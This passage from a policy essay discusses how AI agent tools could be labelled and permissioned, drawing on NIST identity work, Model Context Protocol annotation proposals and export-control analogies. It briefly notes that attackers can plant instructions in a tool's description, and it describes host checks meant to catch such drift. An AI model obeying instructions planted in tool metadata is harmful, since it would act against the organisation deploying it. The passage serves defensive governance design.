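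A separate NIST project deals with agents' identities, which matters to functional permissions because a service can't apply an agent's permissions if it can't tell the agent from its user. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed the paper with a series of blog posts, the second of which, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared on 27 October. The posts aren't binding, but NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications.

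Identity standards can carry a functional category from one system to another, but they don't define it. NIST recommends looking at Rich Authorization Requests, a standard that lets software request a detailed permission where older tokens offer only a broad scope. The sales agent's request could specify the action, the mailbox and the permitted recipients, but the agent's software and the mail service would still need the same definition of "sending". Many organisations aren't ready for this much detail. The OpenID Foundation's response to CAISI (2026) describes a mismatch between the fine-grained answers agent systems expect and the identity systems companies have deployed. Industry guidance is also available in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which reached version 1.0 in March.

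The MCP Tool Annotations Interest Group works most directly on labels. Its charter of 20 April 2026 names facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. According to Model Context Protocol, the group can only make recommendations, and any change to the protocol has to go through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Its first agenda listed four drafts:

| Proposal | Subject |
|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Checking what a tool would do with particular arguments before the call |
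| SEP-1913 | Labels for trust and sensitivity |
| SEP-1984 | A broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools |

A list from the previous month also included separate proposals for `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. Even an approved annotation would only be a hint, so each client would decide whether to act on it.

Pelov's paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, so it has less authority than its format might suggest. It expires on 4 January 2027. Pelov deliberately proposes no mechanism. He asks whether protocols should recognise a class of "bounded" tools, whose inputs, outputs and errors all follow a published contract that software can check. A query for one week's orders could qualify, while a search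 of the open web probably couldn't. He also asks whether this work belongs in the IETF.

It would probably work best to divide the job. The MCP group could maintain the few labels that clients act on, because it is close to the people who would have to implement them. CAISI could define categories for tools outside MCP, such as a shell built into the host. Each company would still have to check the labels on the tools it uses.

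The MCP group's closeness to industry is also a risk. Its participants include Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, which build both hosts and servers. They know which labels are practical, but they also have products that a strict label could slow down. Evans found the same mixture of motives in export control, where countries often draft definitions partly to exclude goods their own companies make. He recommends that officials admit this and publish their methods, even when they have to keep individual cases secret.

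### Rules for keeping categories accurate

Categories need version numbers because a small edit can change what a permission covers. In 2004, the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing one word in the definition of technology for the "use" of a controlled item. The definition listed six activities joined by "and":

operation ∧ installation ∧ maintenance ∧ repair ∧ overhaul ∧ refurbishing

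Information came under the rule only if it covered all six. If the rule had said "and/or", any one would have been enough, so a university might have needed a licence before showing a foreign student how to operate a controlled instrument. The inspector general wanted the department to make the change before telling universities and companies. The department asked them first, received 310 replies, most of them critical, and dropped the idea.

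If a taxonomy has version numbers, a permission can keep its old meaning until the company adopts a new version. But old versions would accumulate, much as Linux must still accept permissions that its developers have since split. Two companies on different versions could also use the same word for different things. The maintainers could set a date for retiring each version, but companies would then have to edit their permissions by that date.

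A company also needs to relabel tools when they change. Export rules already require something like this, since a fuel pump can lose its exemption when its maker increases the flow. A host could automate the first step by storing a digest of the definition that the administrator reviewed, and allowing a call only if this condition holds:

digest(current definition) = digest(reviewed definition)

Pelov has built a prototype that pins definitions in this way and refuses a call when it detects drift. In the mail example, the new `bcc` argument would change the digest, and the host would stop the agent on Monday morning. But the host would also stop the agent if the provider had only corrected a spelling mistake. Ignoring changes in wording would be unsafe, because an attacker can plant instructions in a tool's description. And the digest would stay the same if the provider changed only the code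 on its server. An independent tester could look for such changes, but somebody would have to pay for the tests, and each certificate would cover only the version tested.

Companies need a default for unlabelled tools, and it should be the opposite of the one export agencies use for unlisted goods. Most goods that aren't on a control list can be exported without a licence, although catch-all controls still restrict some of them. This makes sense for trade, because officials couldn't review every shipment of shoes and furniture. But an unlabelled tool may be a shell, so a host should assume that it can do harm, which is also MCP's default. The objection is that publishers leave so many tools unlabelled that a strict default would cause constant interruptions, and companies might switch it off. They could reduce the interruptions by labelling the tools they use most before turning an agent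 on.

When a vendor disputes a label, the decision should be made by someone other than the vendor or the manager who wants fewer approval requests. The satellite disputes show the risk when departments argue over the classification of a product they want to control. A shared body could rule on what a category means, while each company decides whether a particular tool fits it. One objection is that this favours large vendors, which can afford to argue every case. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help small vendors, because they could rely on earlier rulings.

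Exceptions are easier to control if each one records the agent, the tool, the reason and the person who approved it. BIS had to fix its cybersecurity rule because an older exception for encryption lacked one of the new conditions. A company could avoid such gaps by checking each exception against every rule that applies to the tool. These checks take time, and administrators under pressure may copy the last exception they approved. Exceptions can also become so common that the rule hardly matters, as happened with much of the trade in encryption.

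Review dates address slower kinds of drift. Evans recommends that early controls on a new technology include a "validity note", which ends the control unless governments review it in time. The first description of a technology tends to be vague, partly because nobody yet knows which measurements matter. For example, the Wassenaar entry for quantum cryptography, a way of sending encryption keys that should reveal any eavesdropper, has no technical parameters.

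Companies shouldn't copy the validity note exactly. When an export control expires, trade becomes freer. If a label such as "sends data outside the organisation" expired in the same way, a missed review would give the agent more freedom. It would be safer for permissions and exceptions to expire, so that a missed review leaves the agent with less access. This could stop the sales report when someone needs it, and busy reviewers may renew everything without looking. The company could limit both problems by sending reminders and showing reviewers which permissions the agent hasn't used since the last review.

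### A small vocabulary or a large one

Model Context Protocol's maintainers have suggested five questions for judging a new annotation. The table applies them to the proposed `egressHint`, which would mark tools that can send data out:

| Question | Answer for `egressHint` |
|---|---|
| What client behaviour does it enable? | Checking recipients or asking for approval before data leaves |
| Does it need trust to be useful? | Yes, if clients already assume that unlabelled tools can send data |
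| Could `_meta` handle it instead? | Only if the same organisation runs the server and the client |
| Does it help reason about combinations? | Yes, it identifies one part of the lethal trifecta |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint, because only something like a network filter can guarantee that no data leaves |

The `_meta` field lets a developer attach private labels to a tool, under a name such as `com.example/my-field`. This is useful for trying out an idea, but ordinary clients ignore labels they don't recognise.

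Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, said of an early draft of SEP-1984, which proposed new annotations, that he couldn't see how they would change a client's behavior. Whether a label changes behavior is a sensible test, since a label that changes nothing still takes time to write and can be wrong.

Before adding an item to the dual-use list, Wassenaar's members consider whether countries outside the arrangement can supply it, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. MCP's questions have no equivalent of the last criterion. The group should add one, because people often disagree about labels. Before approving an annotation, it could ask several developers to apply the definition to the same 50 tools and see how often they agree.

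The case for a small vocabulary is mostly practical. Publishers already leave many tools unlabelled, and asking them for more labels would probably make this worse. MCP's four hints give ten profiles, and three more yes-or-no hints that applied to every tool would raise the number to 80. More categories also create more overlaps. When two sets of rules covered the same hacking tool, exporters could have exploited the overlap. Developers of autonomous agents have little use for extra labels if they rely on sandboxes.

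Businesses have good reasons to want more than the four hints, which can't express a rule against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication. A vocabulary that is too small also leads people to group unlike actions together, as Linux developers did when they put hundreds of checks under CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The group's charter leaves open whether to keep a few well-defined hints or build a richer vocabulary that others can extend.

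The best-supported additions are labels for private data, untrusted content and sending data out, because rules about combinations need all three. Most other distinctions can begin in `_meta`, where developers can find out whether anyone uses them. A company can still write detailed permissions with a small shared vocabulary. The sales company could combine a shared label for tools that send data out with its own list of approved addresses, which no other company would need to understand.
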